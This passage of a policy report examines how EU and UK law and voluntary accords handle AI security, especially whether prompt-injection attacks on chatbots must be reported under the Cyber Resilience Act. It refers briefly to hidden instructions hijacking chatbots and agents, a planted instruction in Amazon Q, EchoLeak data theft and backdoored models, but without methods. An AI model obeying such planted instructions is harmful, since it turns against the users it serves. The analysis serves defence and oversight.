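There is little evidence of how many organisations follow either document, and no public count of adopters seems to exist. In DSIT's 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. But supporting a rule is easier than following it, and people who answer a consultation on AI security are unusually interested in the subject.

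The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned interviews with five organisations in insurance, banking and media for its 2024 report on AI risks. Some didn't know that they used AI or what risks it brought, and the others knew the risks but lacked the expertise to manage them. The five interviews predate the code, so they can't measure its effect, but they suggest that many operators would need help to follow it.

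Even binding rules can go unnoticed. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but the survey comes from two open-source organisations.

### The EU duty to report

Until 2026, companies disclosed weaknesses in their products mainly by choice, according to Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues' *Get Ready* (2026). Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event affecting hardware or software they sell in the EU.

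The first event that manufacturers must report is an actively exploited vulnerability. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces the definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. The second is a severe incident that affects the product's security. Under Article 14 of the Act, this includes an incident that could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

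The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix is available | Within a month |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared online platform. The report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the company has its main establishment, and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CSIRT then informs its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases it can delay this for security reasons, such as when wider circulation might help attackers.

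These reports don't go to the public, but Article 14 separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and to explain any steps they can take. The Act doesn't set a time limit in hours for this. If a manufacturer doesn't inform its users in good time, a CSIRT can do so instead. Providers of products under the Act therefore can't save money by not telling users.

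Companies have less to fear from breaking the reporting duty for now, because it took effect before the Act's fines. The fines and the Act's other remaining provisions apply from 11 December 2027, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. The fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Whether a hijacked chatbot counts

Whether a manufacturer has to report a prompt injection depends first on whether the chatbot is a product under the Act. The Commission published guidance on this in July 2026. According to the summary in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software is a product only if the customer downloads, installs or otherwise receives it and operates it on their side. Software that runs on the provider's computers generally falls outside the Act. The consultancy Star gives the example of software that people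 use through a browser. A chatbot on a website is therefore probably not covered, although the new Product Liability Directive treats the same chatbot as a product.

The result may differ for someone who uses the same chatbot through a phone app. The app is installed software, and the Act also covers its "remote data processing", meaning processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. A chatbot app can't answer anything without the provider's servers, so the processing on those servers may count. If it does, a successful attack could be reportable because of the people who used the app, while those who used the website would have no right under the Act to hear about it. This is less clear for a company that rents its model from someone else, because it didn't design the model.

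The trade news site Forkast disputes that hosted AI is outside the Act. It claims that AI agents and the servers that run models fall "squarely" within the Act's definition of a product, and that prompt injection can be reportable. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's guidance, but the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The March draft of the guidance, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), still described companies as making software available "for download or remote access".

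The attack must also meet the definition of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. The table shows how both tests would have applied to some of the earlier cases if the duty had been in force at the time.

| Case | Would the maker have had to report it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a web page hijack a chatbot that the user opened in a browser | Probably not, because the software runs remotely |
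| The same instructions hijack the chatbot in the provider's phone app | Possibly, if there is reliable evidence of a real attack |
| EchoLeak | No, because only researchers are known to have used the flaw |
| The planted instruction in Amazon Q | Probably, as a severe incident, because the hostile code was in software that customers installed |

Amazon gave its extension away, but according to Orrick, free software can still count as commercial if it helps its maker earn money from other products. For non-commercial software, ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that open-source stewards, the organisations that support a free project, must report such events to the extent that they are involved in the development.

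The deadlines are also a poor fit for prompt injection. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the weakness fully. In practice, the 14 days would have to start from a partial remedy, such as a new filter.

Users of a hosted chatbot may still be protected by reporting duties in other EU laws, including the GDPR and NIS 2, which covers the cybersecurity of important services. But a planted instruction that biased someone's shopping advice without leaking anything might not trigger the GDPR.

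### The AI Act's cybersecurity rules and their delay

The EU's AI Act has a more direct rule, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that companies use to select job applicants or decide on loans, and AI used as a safety part in products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

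A tool that ranks CVs would fall under this rule, so its provider would have to deal with the kind of hidden text that fooled the hiring agent in HAT-Lab. A general assistant that answers email or compares travel fares usually wouldn't be covered, although a hijacked one can do its user just as much harm. The Act does require developers of the most capable general models to protect the models and the computers they run on.

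High-risk systems were due to meet these requirements from August 2026, or from August 2027 if they were part of products regulated by other EU safety laws. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, this article's duty to make a CV-ranking tool resist hidden instructions isn't enforceable.

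### The case for leaving it to companies

President Trump is the most prominent opponent of binding rules. In September 2026 he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit, although Trump called it "morally binding". Yet OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules earlier that month, Reuters reported.

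Speed is a good argument for the voluntary approach. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and most of it won't apply until December 2027. DSIT consulted on its code in May 2024 and published it eight months later. Between the Commission's proposal and December 2027, companies went from launching the first popular chatbots to selling agents that run commands on customers' computers. A detailed law can also keep requiring a method after attackers learn to evade it, and small companies find it harder to pay for the paperwork.

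Supporters of the voluntary approach add that companies already have reasons to protect their systems, because a provider known for bad security will lose customers. This incentive works only if customers can tell which providers are secure.

### Why customers can't reward security they can't see

The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether the car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't.

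AI assistants can have the same problem. Suppose half the providers spend £16 per customer per month and protect their assistants well, while the other half spend £8 and protect them badly. Customers would pay £20 for a well-protected assistant and £10 for a badly protected one. If they could tell the two apart, both kinds would sell at a profit.

Because customers can't tell which assistants are well protected, they will pay at most the average value, £15. Good providers lose £1 on every customer at that price, so they leave the market or cut their spending on security. Customers who realise this expect only badly protected assistants and won't pay more than £10. Nobody can then buy a well-protected assistant, even though people would pay £20 for one that costs £16 to provide.

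If at least 60% of providers were good, the average value would be £16 or more and the good providers could stay in business. But each of them could still save £8 per customer by secretly cutting its security, since customers wouldn't notice and would keep paying the same price.

A trustworthy public test would let good providers charge more than bad ones again. In this example, a well-protected assistant creates £4 of value per customer per month and a badly protected one creates £2, so testing would be worthwhile if it cost less than that £2 difference. A legal minimum standard of protection could have the same effect by removing the badly protected assistants, but people who only want dinner recipes would lose the cheap option.

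Akerlof's model fits AI imperfectly, because his sellers know what they are selling. An AI provider may sincerely believe that its model is clean when it contains a backdoor, so a rule requiring it to disclose what it knows wouldn't help. Reputation is also a stronger incentive for large companies that expect to be selling assistants in ten years. Visible failures do damage a provider's reputation, as xAI found with Grok. But customers don't notice a theft like EchoLeak, so it harms the provider's reputation only if someone publishes it.

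The outside auditors in the White House accord could make security visible to customers by publishing comparable results for all six companies. If the results stay private, customers will know only that an audit took place.

### The limits of notice

A duty to notify can shorten only the part of an attack that comes after someone detects it. If a compromise goes unnoticed for 100 days and the company then warns its users after one day instead of five, their exposure falls from 105 days to 101, or by about 4%.

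If AWS became aware of the Amazon Q attack when it removed the hostile code from the source, the Cyber Resilience Act would have required it to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The clean version was already out by then, so notifying users at the same time would have prevented few downloads of the compromised version. But people who still had that version could have removed it about four days sooner.

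The rule also depends on what a manufacturer knows. The 24-hour period starts once a first assessment has established the problem with reasonable certainty, but the reporting platform doesn't record that moment for an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard notes that either a customer's complaint or the company's own monitoring can start the period. Even so, a company that monitors its systems closely will have more to report than one that rarely checks them. The Act partly corrects this from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to test their products regularly and revise the tests as new threats appear.

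Users may also stop reading notices. Someone with 30 apps that each send two security notices a year would get 60, most of them about problems that an automatic update had already fixed. HAT-Lab's participants often missed even a single warning beside the reply they were reading. Under Article 14, manufacturers should, where appropriate, give the information in a form that software can process, which partly solves the problem. A phone could then compare the notice with its installed apps and alert its owner only when they needed to do something, such as delete a planted memory.

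Authorities have a different difficulty because they mostly rely on the manufacturer for information. A CSIRT that receives a report about a hijacked assistant doesn't have the provider's logs. Checking a large model for backdoors takes specialists and computing power, and governments compete for both with the companies they oversee. The British government's AI Security Institute has the expertise and helped run the competition to hijack AI agents, but it tests unreleased models only by agreement with their developers, who can refuse.

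A government could make better use of limited staff by testing how well providers detect attacks instead of looking for every attack itself. With legal authority, it could plant harmless instructions in a provider's live system without telling the staff who monitor it, and measure how long they take to notice. A provider that took three weeks to find a sentence added to its own system prompt would have a hard time arguing that its users should have found it first. If the government published the detection times, customers could compare providers without understanding the models.
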